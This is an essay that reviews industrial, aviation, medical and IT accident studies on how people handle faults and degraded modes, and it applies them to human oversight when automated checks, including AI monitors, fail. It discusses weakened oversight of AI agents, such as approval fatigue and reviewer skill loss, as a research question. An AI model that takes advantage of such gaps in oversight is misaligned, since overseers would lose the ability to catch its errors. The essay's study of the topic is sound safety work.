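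*An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* (Dźwiarek, 2004) attributes 54 of 144 machine accidents in Poland (38%) to control systems. Of those 54, 22 were serious, compared with 7 of the other 90. The 38% is well above the Swedish tenth, but "improper functioning" included controls that had worked exactly as built. In 58% of the 54 cases the machine lacked a safety function, such as a device to detect a person in the danger zone, and in another 4% the designers had defined the function wrongly. The remaining accidents, about 20, involved component failures, software errors or outside interference. They make up 14% of the 144, which is close to the Swedish figure, although the categories don't match exactly.

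These results make it unlikely that faulty sensors are the main cause, despite the photobeam and forklift accidents. Some of the defective parts in Sweden may well have been sensors. But when a corrected part starts the machine, the accident happens partly because the sensor works properly.

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) analysed 303 reports of robot accidents and sorted the accidents into seven types, based on which robot characteristics, errors and working conditions occurred together. "Sensor and signal communication errors" became more frequent in the later reports, which may mean that sensor problems are becoming more common, but one type, "unexpected activation", accounted for over 60% of the accidents throughout.

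### Unexpected starts

The figure was even higher in an older Swedish study cited in the ILO Encyclopaedia (Backström and Harms-Ringdahl, 1984), where the "unexpected start" of a machine part caused the injury in 84% of 177 automation accidents. The share of accidents with technical faults in the later set of 76 was also 84%, but this is a coincidence.

An "unexpected" start is one that the person did not expect, although the machine may have been following its program. People rarely put a hand where they expect something to move, so almost any injury from a machine that had been standing still will count as an unexpected start. The high percentages are therefore less informative than they look. Prevention depends on understanding why the person thought the machine would stay still.

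Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, offer a partial answer from 262 accident reports. They coded the worker and robot errors in each report, then drew a network linking errors that occurred in the same accident. The most common link was between a worker's failure to lock off the power properly and a robot's inability to detect people and stop. Often the worker had also misjudged whether the robot was active, especially if it had looked inactive beforehand. This misjudgment was linked to nine different robot errors, more than most other human errors were. That shows the mistake is dangerous in many circumstances, but the count doesn't measure how many accidents it caused, because each link counts once however many accidents it appeared in.

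Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reports also lacked the detail needed to explain the workers' mistakes. Researchers at the same two universities, in New Zealand and Singapore, worked on the analysis of 303 reports. The two collections of reports probably overlap, so neither study should count as independent confirmation of the other.

Inexperience explains only some of the misjudgments. In a third of the accidents Döös and Backström studied, the injured person encountered the equipment's faults daily, and around 40% of the injured were in the danger area several times a day. Many said afterwards that they had thought they or the technology had the risk under control. For others, the task was very unusual, because they were new to the job or the machine seldom had that problem.

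Sometimes the person inside a machine is right that it has stopped, but a colleague then starts it. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reproduces the official account of a worker who died while cleaning an industrial mixer. A supervisor switched it on from a remote control panel, assuming a small switch on the mixer was open. He did not know anyone was inside and could not see the mixer from where he stood. The worker was cleaning rather than correcting a fault, but the same thing can happen during a repair. In a few of the Swedish cases, two people were dealing with a stoppage together and one made the error that injured the other.

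### Bypassed safety devices

An interlock on the gate is supposed to protect people even if they misjudge the machine, but in 12 of 75 Swedish automation accidents (16%), someone had disconnected or circumvented a safety device, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery* (Chinniah, 2015) describes a French study in which Charpentier examined 457 automation accidents and found guards or safety devices present in 45%. Bypassing accounted for 30% of the reasons why accidents happened despite guards. If that percentage applies to the same 45%, bypassing played a part in about 14% of all the accidents, which is similar to the Swedish figure.

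Safeguards can also fail without being bypassed. Chinniah notes that some machines in the 76 Swedish accidents had little or no safeguarding. Some safeguards cut the power but did not stop all movement, because of inertia or stored energy. Others were unsuitable for the task, for example because the worker needed the power on.

People often bypass safeguards to get their work done. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes ambitious operators who will no longer accept the delay of correcting disturbances according to the instructions. At the pallet conveyor, even a one-minute restart after each jam would have added up to more than an hour per shift. The supervisors and all the operators there knew the interlock was disabled.

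Tampering with machine safeguards seems to be widespread. EUROGIP's *Germany: handling of machine safety devices in question* reports on a survey of 840 workplace safety specialists between 2019 and 2022. They estimated that it happens, at least temporarily, on more than a quarter of machines and causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. The specialists also reported more accidents where managers tolerated frequent tampering, but someone who has just dealt with an accident may be quicker to describe the managers as tolerant.

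About 15% of accidents involve bypassing and a quarter of machines have bypassed safeguards, but these figures don't show how much bypassing raises the risk of an accident. The percentages come from different countries and decades, and the German survey counts a machine as bypassed even if its guard is off for only an hour a month. Many of the machines in the accident studies also had no safeguard to bypass. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to compare similar machines with their safeguards working and bypassed, over the same number of interventions.

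Haste can be dangerous even when every safeguard is connected. Toulouse (2002), in *Accident risks in disturbance recovery in an automated batch-production system*, interviewed workers at an industrial bakery about how they dealt with disturbances on an automated bread line. The risks came from poor access to the equipment and from the need to act quickly, before the line shut down or material was damaged. The pallet operator had both problems, since production demands were high and the space inside the machine was dark and cramped. Interviews like Toulouse's can identify these risks but can't measure how many injuries they cause.

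### Faults that people learn to live with

The pallets had been jamming on and off since the machine was installed about a year earlier. Long-standing faults like this were common. In 17 of the 28 accidents whose technical problems were closely examined, the fault had been present for some time and nobody had fixed it. Only five involved a defect that had not appeared before. Some faults had returned after a repair.

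Repeated minor corrections can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose that clearing a jam injures someone once in 10,000 times. An operator who clears 65 jams a shift would have a 94% chance of getting through ten shifts unhurt, and could reasonably feel that the job was safe. Over 220 shifts, the same rate would produce an average of 1.4 injuries. A safer method of clearing jams might halve that number. A repair that halved the number of jams would also halve the injuries, and it would save production time.

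To find out why operators put up with such faults, Döös studied 14 operators on two automated lines that made transmission shafts. In interviews and on the shop floor, Döös found that all of them, including the most skilled, sometimes made temporary fixes and regarded knowing when to do so as part of the job. None of them thought it reasonable to stop production for every fault. The accident files had given the impression that unskilled people were patching up symptoms.

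Operators tended to choose a temporary fix when they were behind schedule, had few pieces left in an order, or faced a fault that was rare, irregular or hard to understand. They looked for a lasting solution when a fault was a recurring nuisance, when it threatened the machine or product quality, or when they knew what to do. One operator was pleased with how he had handled an overheating motor. He guessed the cause almost immediately, let the motor cool and restarted it, and did the same whenever the fault returned. The machine was due for replacement within months, so a proper repair may not have been worth the trouble.

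These criteria make sense for production but less so for safety. An intermittent fault that nobody understands is likely to get a temporary fix, but such faults also make a machine's next movement hard to predict. Döös does not list danger to the operator among the reasons for a lasting repair, though the list is not meant to be complete.

A fault may also go without a lasting repair because nobody regards it as a fault. According to Toulouse, the measures taken against disturbances at the bakery seemed to depend on what managers and operators considered a disturbance. In studies that Döös reviews, operators spent between 3% and 27% of their working time handling disturbances, and half of it at one company with severe problems. People who spend that much time clearing stoppages may come to see them as ordinary work and stop reporting them.

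### Which mechanisms need a body near the machine

Backström's conditions for an injury include a person in the zone where the machine moves. If the troubleshooter had made the same correction by remote control from another room, the dark, cramped space at the pallet conveyor and the speed of the packaging machine would not have mattered. Inertia and trapped air pressure could still have moved a machine after it was switched off, but it would not have hit the troubleshooter. These mechanisms mainly explain why someone close to a machine could not get out of its way.

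Other mechanisms would have operated even if the person making the repair had been far from the machine. The turning table would still have started when the engine block reached its position. A start signal left in the controls could still have set off a movement later, and a supervisor could still have switched on a machine without knowing that someone was working on it. In each case, a person only has to change or restart a system without knowing what it will do next. The harm would then depend on what else was in the way, which might be another worker, the product or the machine itself.

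People can also bypass safeguards, rush and tolerate faults without being near the machine. A disabled interlock might have protected equipment rather than people, and operators can clear a recurring fault from a control room as often as from inside a safety fence.

Distance can make it harder to know a system's state, because the person has to rely on what the controls display. On one line Döös studied, a lathe kept displaying a clamping error although nothing was wrong with it. An operator worked out from a tiny mark on the metal that a problem at the previous lathe was making the shafts slightly too short. Another operator learned that a burst of apparently unrelated alarms typically meant a single faulty circuit board. Anyone who had believed these messages would have started by adjusting equipment that was working properly.

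Something similar could happen with software. A technician who clears a failed task that is blocking a queue may release every task behind it, including some that are out of date or that someone meant to cancel. The technician would be like the operator who freed the engine block, except that the consequences would fall on whoever depended on those tasks. This comparison is an inference, since these accident studies cover only physical machinery.

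## Does the pattern hold when the operator is not the one in danger?

A person who handles a fault badly can hurt people who are nowhere near the repair. Five well-documented failures show this: an airliner crash, a series of radiation overdoses, a subway collision, a mid-air collision and an outage of an internet storage service. In four of them, the people at the controls were not in danger. The airliner's pilots died with their passengers, but not because they were close to the part they were trying to fix.

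### Resetting the same fault again

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 was cruising from Surabaya towards Singapore when its rudder travel limiter failed. The limiter restricts how far the rudder can swing at high speed, to protect the aircraft's structure. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the fault to cracked solder in the limiter's electronics. When the limiter fails, the limit stays where it was and the rudder still works, so the fault by itself did not endanger the flight.

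The procedure shown on the cockpit display for the fault was to switch two flight computers off and on again, one at a time, using overhead buttons. The pilots did this three times in about a quarter of an hour, and each time the limiter recovered and then failed again. After the fourth alert, the flight recorder captured a different pattern. It matched one from three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the same computers on the ground by pulling their circuit breakers. KNKT concluded that someone in the cockpit had probably pulled the breakers in flight.

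When both computers lost power, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also dropped into a mode without the usual protections against banking too steeply or stalling. Power came back within seconds, but the protections stayed off because nobody then pressed the buttons to re-engage the computers. The rudder had moved two degrees, which rolled the aircraft left at six degrees a second. Nobody touched the controls for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft was banked at 54 degrees. The copilot pulled the nose up. A stall warning began 33 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued almost without a break until the end of the recording. The aircraft hit the sea within about four minutes of the reset, and all 162 people on board died.

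The captain had been on the aircraft when the engineer reset the breakers on the ground. He had asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back, and the engineer had replied that he could reset whenever an instruction to do so appeared on the cockpit display. No instruction to pull these breakers ever appeared, and they were not on the list of breakers that pilots could reset in flight. But the handbook also required the crew to "fully understand the consequences" before resetting any other computer, and KNKT thought a pilot could read this as permission. The captain had watched the reset do no harm at the gate, where the autopilot is not flying the aircraft, and might well have believed that he understood the consequences.

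The reset created the emergency, but it did not make the crash inevitable. KNKT also criticised how the pilots handled the aircraft afterwards. The captain repeatedly called "pull down", a contradictory instruction, and the copilot kept pulling back while the captain pushed forward. The airline had trained neither of them to recover an A320 from such an extreme position, because the manufacturer considered such training unnecessary, in its manual, for an aircraft with so many protections.

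As with the jamming pallets in Sweden, people had put up with the fault for a long time. The airline recorded 23 problems with the limiter in 2014, and mechanics usually reset the computers, ran a test that the system passed, and closed the case. On a flight nine days before the crash, the fault came back 13 times, but the crew used the approved buttons and there was no accident.

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, also got used to a fault that a keystroke seemed to clear. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine often paused during treatment and displayed a message that explained little, such as "Malfunction" followed by a number. The operator could then press P, for "proceed", up to five times before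 the machine required a full restart. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 such malfunctions on some days, most of them unrelated to patient safety.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator kept pressing P to continue, with the same result each time, until the machine had made five attempts. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A normal treatment is around 200. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

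In March 1986, the operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, pressed P after "Malfunction 54" appeared with a reading that suggested too small a dose. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. The operator was in another room and could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later from the effects of the overdose.

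Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks that could stop a dangerous beam independently of the computer, but the Therac-25 left much of this protection to software. The exposure window therefore began at installation, as it may have in the photobeam case.

Not all the overdoses happened because operators resumed treatment. The first burst at Tyler came before anyone pressed P. Three weeks later, another patient at the same clinic received a fatal overdose in a single burst, and the operator did not resume. Pressing P made some accidents worse, probably much worse in Hamilton, but a design error in the software could cause a fatal overdose even if the operator did not press it.

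### Directing traffic by hand

The collision on Line 10 of the Shanghai subway is the clearest of the five cases of human fallback. *Negligence cited in subway accident* (Wu, 2011) reports the findings of the official investigation. On 27 September 2011, construction work at a station cut the power to the line's signals. The automatic train control stopped working, so staff switched to manual control and directed the trains by telephone. One train stopped in the tunnel between two stations, and staff ordered another to proceed towards it. The second train's driver saw the stationary train and braked, but hit it at 35 kilometres an hour. Nobody died, but the crash injured 295 people.

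SHINE's *Human error blamed for Metro crash* explains that under telephone dispatch, a train may go only after the train in front has left the section between two stations. Applying this rule requires knowing where the front train is. According to Wu, the dispatcher did not know exactly where the trains were when he gave his orders, and the station staff accepted an order that the regulations required them to refuse. The dispatcher and the station staff each missed a chance to stop the second train.

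ABC News' *Shanghai Subway Crash Enrages Chinese 'Netizens'* (2011) puts the signal failure at 2:10 p.m. and the collision at 2:51 p.m., so the exposure window lasted 41 minutes. Everyone involved knew about the failure, and the trains had reportedly slowed down. Staff were dispatching trains by telephone in place of the signals. Luo Yanyun, a professor of urban rail at Tongji University, told SHINE that this method was usually an operator's last choice and relatively unsafe, but that the staff should still have avoided the accident. The headlines were about negligence, and the authorities punished twelve people. But the investigators also found that the backup power system had been installed wrongly. A working backup might have kept the signals on and made telephone dispatch unnecessary.

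A Japanese subway had come close to the same accident a year earlier. The Japan Transport Safety Board's case summary *ATCが故障した列車に対して、代用閉そく方式が施行されずに運転が継続され、他の列車が停車している進路に進入した事例* describes a train whose automatic control stopped it 17 metres after it left a station in March 2010. The control centre told the driver to switch the automatic control off and carry on, but nobody introduced the substitute method for keeping trains apart. Several stations later, the train entered a route on which another train was standing, and the driver made an emergency stop about 60 metres short of it. In both cities, staff kept trains moving without making sure that the track ahead was clear. The last protection was a driver's eyesight, which was enough to prevent a collision in Japan.

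The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, began with no fault at all. On the night of 1 July 2002, technicians at the air traffic control centre in Zurich were changing how its computers divided up the upper airspace. The centre was therefore in a degraded mode because of planned work, and nobody was troubleshooting. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence almost to the second, here in universal time:

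- At 21:13, the technicians switched the controllers' screens to a fallback mode. By 21:18, the screens no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans automatically, and they no longer displayed a visual warning when two aircraft were on course to come too close.
- At about 21:15, the second of the two controllers went to rest, as the night shift usually did when traffic was light. Management knew about this habit and tolerated it.
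- After 21:23, the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off.
- At 21:33:24, an alarm at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe showed that a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging. The controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and could not get through.
- At 21:35:32, the two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The remaining controller in Zurich was working at two desks because he had to guide a delayed Airbus into a small airport on a different radio frequency. He noticed late that the Russian airliner and the cargo jet were on a collision course, and he told the Russian crew to descend. The automatic collision-avoidance systems on board the two aircraft told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

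The fallback mode greatly reduced the controller's warning time. The visual warning, designed to appear two minutes before two aircraft came too close, was missing. Zurich still had an audible alarm, but it sounded only 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room heard it. The alarm in Karlsruhe came 128 seconds before the collision. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that somebody had also programmed the backup telephone system incorrectly.

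The controller may not have known how much of his equipment was unavailable. A memorandum mentioned that he would have to work in fallback mode, but did not say that this removed the visual warning. It did not mention the telephones. He and his colleague said that they had not known of the written instructions, and the system manager who briefed them did not explain the effects of disconnecting the main radar computer. Nobody had told the controller that a member of management standing nearby was there to coordinate with the technicians.

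Even so, BFU does not list the fallback mode among the causes in its summary. It names the controller's late reaction, the Russian crew's descent, confusing international rules about the on-board system, and a company that let one controller work alone at night. Working alone at night was normal practice in Zurich, whether or not technicians were at work. Even with the screens in the same state, a second controller at the other desk might have prevented the collision. The accident is good evidence that a degraded mode can remove several warnings at once, but weaker evidence that the degraded mode caused the deaths.

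### A repair command with too wide a reach

In February 2017, a repair to one computer service brought down others. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes what happened. S3 stores files for many websites and other businesses. While staff were investigating why its billing system was running slowly, an authorised employee, following an established procedure, entered a command to take a few servers out of use. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed far more servers than intended.

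Some of those servers supported the index that records where every stored file is, and others supported the system that assigns space to new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which took longer than expected because S3 had grown enormously in the years since Amazon last fully restarted them in its larger regions. The disruption in the region lasted from 9:37 a.m. until 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, Amazon also could not update its public status page, because the page relied on S3.

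The slow billing system had not stopped anyone from reaching their files, so here too the attempted repair did far more damage than the fault. The tool had never had a minimum number of servers it must leave running, so the protection was missing rather than switched off. Amazon later added a minimum and made the tool remove servers more slowly. The harm described in the account was commercial rather than physical, and it fell on Amazon's customers and the people who used their services.

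### Making do

Johnson and Shea (2008), in *A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation*, examine four accidents in rail and air traffic management to explain why teams keep running safety-critical systems when important equipment is out of action, for example during routine maintenance. They mainly attribute this to a culture of "making do", in which equipment regularly falls short of what staff and managers expect, so staff develop workarounds to keep the service going. These workarounds show skill and flexibility, but they also undermine safety. The description probably also fits Döös's operators, who thought it unreasonable to stop production for every fault.

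In the model from Johnson's *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, equipment failures and staff shortages push an organization from normal operations into a degraded mode. Heavy traffic or extreme weather can push it into what he calls abnormal operations. A trigger such as one person's mistake may then turn either state into an emergency. Überlingen fits this model. The fallback mode and the colleague's absence had degraded the service, the delayed Airbus added to the workload, and the late instruction to descend was the trigger.

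The model would explain why people tolerate degraded modes. If an emergency also needs a trigger, most shifts in a degraded mode will end uneventfully, and staff will conclude that they can cope. But the model could fit almost any accident, because investigators can nearly always find some shortage and some mistake. It is more useful as a checklist for managers planning overnight maintenance than as evidence that degraded modes are dangerous.

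ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, provides evidence from a larger number of accidents. ARIA (2011), a review of plants that had kept older manual controls alongside automatic ones, found that the combination "is not without risk". Plants keep the manual controls to continue running in degraded mode, for instance during maintenance or a start-up. One plausible danger is that a person operating a valve by hand, much like the operator who freed the engine block, does not know what the automatic system is about to do with the rest of the plant.

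The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* examines 325 accidents from the same database, up to the end of 2012, that involved the part of an automated system that processes information, including the people in the control room. More than half happened outside normal operation, such as during maintenance or restarts. Mistakes by people monitoring the process from a distance were a direct cause more often than broken components. The victims were usually employees working near the equipment rather than the person in the control room, and nearly three in ten accidents polluted the environment.

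These figures fit the pattern, but like those for start-ups at refineries, they are shares of accidents rather than rates. However, in 50 of the collection's 325 cases, an accident happened or got worse because a plant had too little automation. Relying on people to do all the checking was no safer at a refinery on the Loire, where a pipe without remote monitoring leaked in March 2008. Five hours passed before a person on a barge noticed oil on the water, and by then 478 tonnes had escaped.

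### Features that recur

The five main cases have less in common than they seem to at first. In particular, the protection that might have prevented the harm was missing for different reasons:

| Case | Why the protection was missing | Time from its loss to the harm | What the person acting did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirAsia 8501 | The reset itself removed it | Under 4 minutes | Probably, that the reset would disconnect the autopilot |
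| Therac-25 | Designers left it out | Never present | That the patient had already received a huge dose |
| Shanghai Line 10 | Power failure | 41 minutes | Where the trains were |
| Überlingen | Planned maintenance | About 17 minutes | That two aircraft were converging |
| Amazon S3 | Designers left it out | Never present | That the command covered servers other systems needed |

Shanghai is the only one of the five cases in which an automatic protection failed unexpectedly and people took over its job. It is therefore the closest to a human fallback for a failed AI monitor, but one case is very little evidence. The AirAsia and Amazon cases are closer to a different risk, that somebody fixing a minor fault disables something more important.

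In all five cases, the person who acted was missing a crucial fact about the state of the system. As with "unexpected starts" at machines, that is true of almost any accident, so why the person didn't know is more informative. In Shanghai and Zurich, the equipment that failed or was switched off would normally have supplied the missing fact, so people lost their best source of information about a task at the same time as they took it over. With the Therac-25, the display still worked but showed wrong information. On the aircraft and at Amazon, nobody had a convenient way to see what else depended on the part they were resetting or removing.

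In these cases, the service also kept running while people worked on the fault. The aircraft was in the air, passengers were in the tunnels, a patient was on the table and customers were using the servers. A mechanic who straightens a part in an empty factory with the power off can make the same misjudgment and hurt nobody. Stopping was not always possible, since an aircraft cannot pause at 32,000 feet, but in two of the cases the repair could have waited. The AirAsia pilots could have cleared the alert from the display and flown on to Singapore without a working limiter, although KNKT notes that they had no approved procedure for silencing an alarm that kept coming back. Amazon could also have put off its repair, because the billing system was only running slowly.

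Familiarity with the fault is a weaker pattern. It mattered on the AirAsia flight and with the Therac-25, where a quick fix had worked many times before, but it is not an obvious factor in the other three cases. In Shanghai and Zurich, if anything, the trouble was that people had to work in an unfamiliar way at short notice.

### Interventions that ended safely

These five cases can't establish how often such interventions go wrong. We know of them because they ended badly, and this section includes them because they resemble the accidents at machines. If a dispatcher runs trains by telephone for 41 minutes and the signals come back without an accident, there is no long investigation report to find. Estimating a rate requires records that include the successes.

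A surgical team that deals with a robot fault during an operation is in much the same position as the Therac-25 operators, because the patient bears the risk. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 536 concerned system errors, in which the robot displayed an error code or went into a fault state. The team restarted the system in 231 cases, switched to surgery without the robot in 330, and postponed the operation in 133. Some teams evidently did more than one of these.

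The people who filed the 536 reports classed 23 as injuries and one as a death, or about 4.5% together. The true share is probably lower, because manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, whereas a restart that fixed the problem in two minutes may never have reached the database. It could instead be higher, because Alemzadeh and colleagues found injuries elsewhere in the collection filed as malfunctions or under "other". The totals also don't distinguish harm caused by the fault itself from harm the team did while dealing with it. They do show that switching to manual work in the middle of a dangerous task usually ends without a reported injury, at least when the people taking over are surgeons who already know how to operate without the robot.

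The evidence from aviation covers far more cases. Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record what goes wrong and how the pilots respond. A working group on flight-deck automation, set up by the US aviation authorities and industry, used these observations in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). The report said that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

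Holbrook and colleagues (2019), at NASA and elsewhere, used this figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* to estimate how many successes the accident files leave out. Airline jets made about 244 million flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If pilots handled a malfunction on 20% of the flights, they did so on nearly 49 million. If human error caused 80% of the accidents, a commonly quoted share, it caused about 310. On these assumptions, pilots managed a malfunction safely about 157,000 times for every accident attributed to human error. Holbrook and colleagues argue that safety research has concentrated on the 310 accidents and learned very little from the 49 million flights, so they also interviewed pilots and controllers about how they keep ordinary work safe.

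The successes surely vastly outnumber the failures. But that ratio makes the pilots' interventions look more important than the data can prove, because a malfunction may be trivial and many of the flights would have ended safely if the pilots had done nothing. For example, the AirAsia flight on which the limiter failed 13 times would count as a success, even though the failures did not threaten that flight and the same fault led to a catastrophe nine days later.

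The accident rate on flights with a malfunction can also be very low and still be higher than on other flights. Neither publication separates the accidents on flights with a malfunction from the rest, but suppose, for illustration, that they made up half of the 388. Flights with a malfunction would then have had about one accident per 250,000 flights, and other flights about one per million. The risk would be four times as high with a malfunction, but a pilot could still deal with malfunctions for a whole career without an accident. This example shows why the five disasters and the 49 million uneventful flights do not contradict each other.

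Airline pilots are also unusually well placed to handle failures. They practise them in simulators, work in pairs and have written procedures for most alerts. The dispatchers in Shanghai and the controller in Zurich had at most some of these advantages. A railway could find out how much this difference matters by logging every period of telephone dispatch, with its length, the number of train movements and any breach of the rule about clear sections. The log would include near misses like the one in Japan, as well as every time a driver switched off the automatic control and the track ahead was empty.

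## How well do people check work when the automated check is missing?

Airline pilots practise handling failures in simulators because ordinary flights on autopilot give them few chances to. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this problem gets worse as automation improves. Engineers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but still expect a person to take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. That person no longer gets daily practice, and must do the part of the job that the engineers did not know how to automate.

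Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with only a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. According to Bainbridge, someone who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner, because fine timing deteriorates without use. The operator then has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Since people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than average then.

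Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching alone doesn't provide. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a plant could have skilled operators to fall back on for years and then lose them to retirement, even if the equipment stayed the same.

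Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument with few measurements, so it doesn't show how fast skills fade or how much worse people perform. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, concluded that the same problems remained despite faster and more reliable technology.

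### Why a takeover can go badly

A person who takes over a check may not know the current situation, may rely too much on the automated aid, or may have lost the skill to do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats these problems separately because they need different remedies, though writers often merge them.

Even a highly skilled operator can lack knowledge of the system's current state. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over when an alarm sounds has no such time. In Shanghai, the dispatcher's main problem was that he did not know where the trains were, and more practice at dispatching would not have fixed that. An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault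 becomes too large, so the person may take over a process that is already in serious trouble.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found this bias in both experts and beginners and reported that training and instructions had not prevented it. The bias is mainly a danger while a checker works or only appears to, because people keep receiving its advice until a failure is announced.

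Lost skill is easy to miss because the results stay good while the automated check works. Requiring people to approve everything themselves is the simplest remedy, but it does not ensure that they check what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it supports this loss of ability as a plausible risk but does not measure how quickly it happens.

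### Experiments with failing automation

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the expert system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control the system had left them. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Skills have little time to decay during an experiment like this, so the delay is better evidence about lost awareness than about lost skill.

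*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a simulated control task into parts: watching the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with these parts split between person and computer in different ways, and the automation sometimes failed. People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

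*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance after a failure. These drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. By that distinction, a tool that highlights suspicious lines of code would be safer than a monitor that decides which commands may run. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments long predate the use of language models as monitors.

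The trade-off may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it among nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulations, although Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those simulations had not tested it properly. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson argue that experiments treat automation failure too simply, often as one function that stops or gives a wrong answer. In real events, the automation may work exactly as designed and still cause trouble because of how it interacts with other equipment or what the operators believe about it.

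The accidents in the previous sections support this criticism. The Therac-25's display kept working but misled its operators, and the controller at Überlingen did not know that several aids had become unavailable during planned work. An experiment in which one aid clearly fails is most relevant to announced failures such as the one in Shanghai, and much less relevant to the other two.

### Skill loss in pilots and doctors

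Researchers have to test working professionals to study skills that have had years to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognizing failed instruments.

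Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. They may have practised the tasks less, or people who daydream may be worse at them anyway. The difference between manual and mental skills is discouraging for AI oversight, since reviewing code or a model's answers requires almost no manual skill.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience did. Regulators already require some recent practice from pilots and reactor operators, but a 2016 US government audit found that the aviation regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

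The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool to help detect adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

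Gan and Gan point out that because the study is observational, it is hard to separate lost skill from other changes. If the later patients were younger or healthier, they would have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors might also have been busier. Researchers can adjust for the differences they record, but the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who spent the same months without the tool.

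Even if the AI tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a tool pointing things out. If so, a reminder to slow down might restore their performance. To test this, researchers could ask doctors to examine the same recorded procedures before and after several months with the tool, with plenty of time and no help. If the doctors could still find the adenomas, their habits would have changed rather than their skill.

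### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Unlike the doctors, who had no say in how good the tool was, an organization chooses how much practice to keep for its reviewers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, modelled that choice. Any neglect of training in their model is deliberate, because the organization foresees that skills will fade and bears the full loss from every error that gets through.

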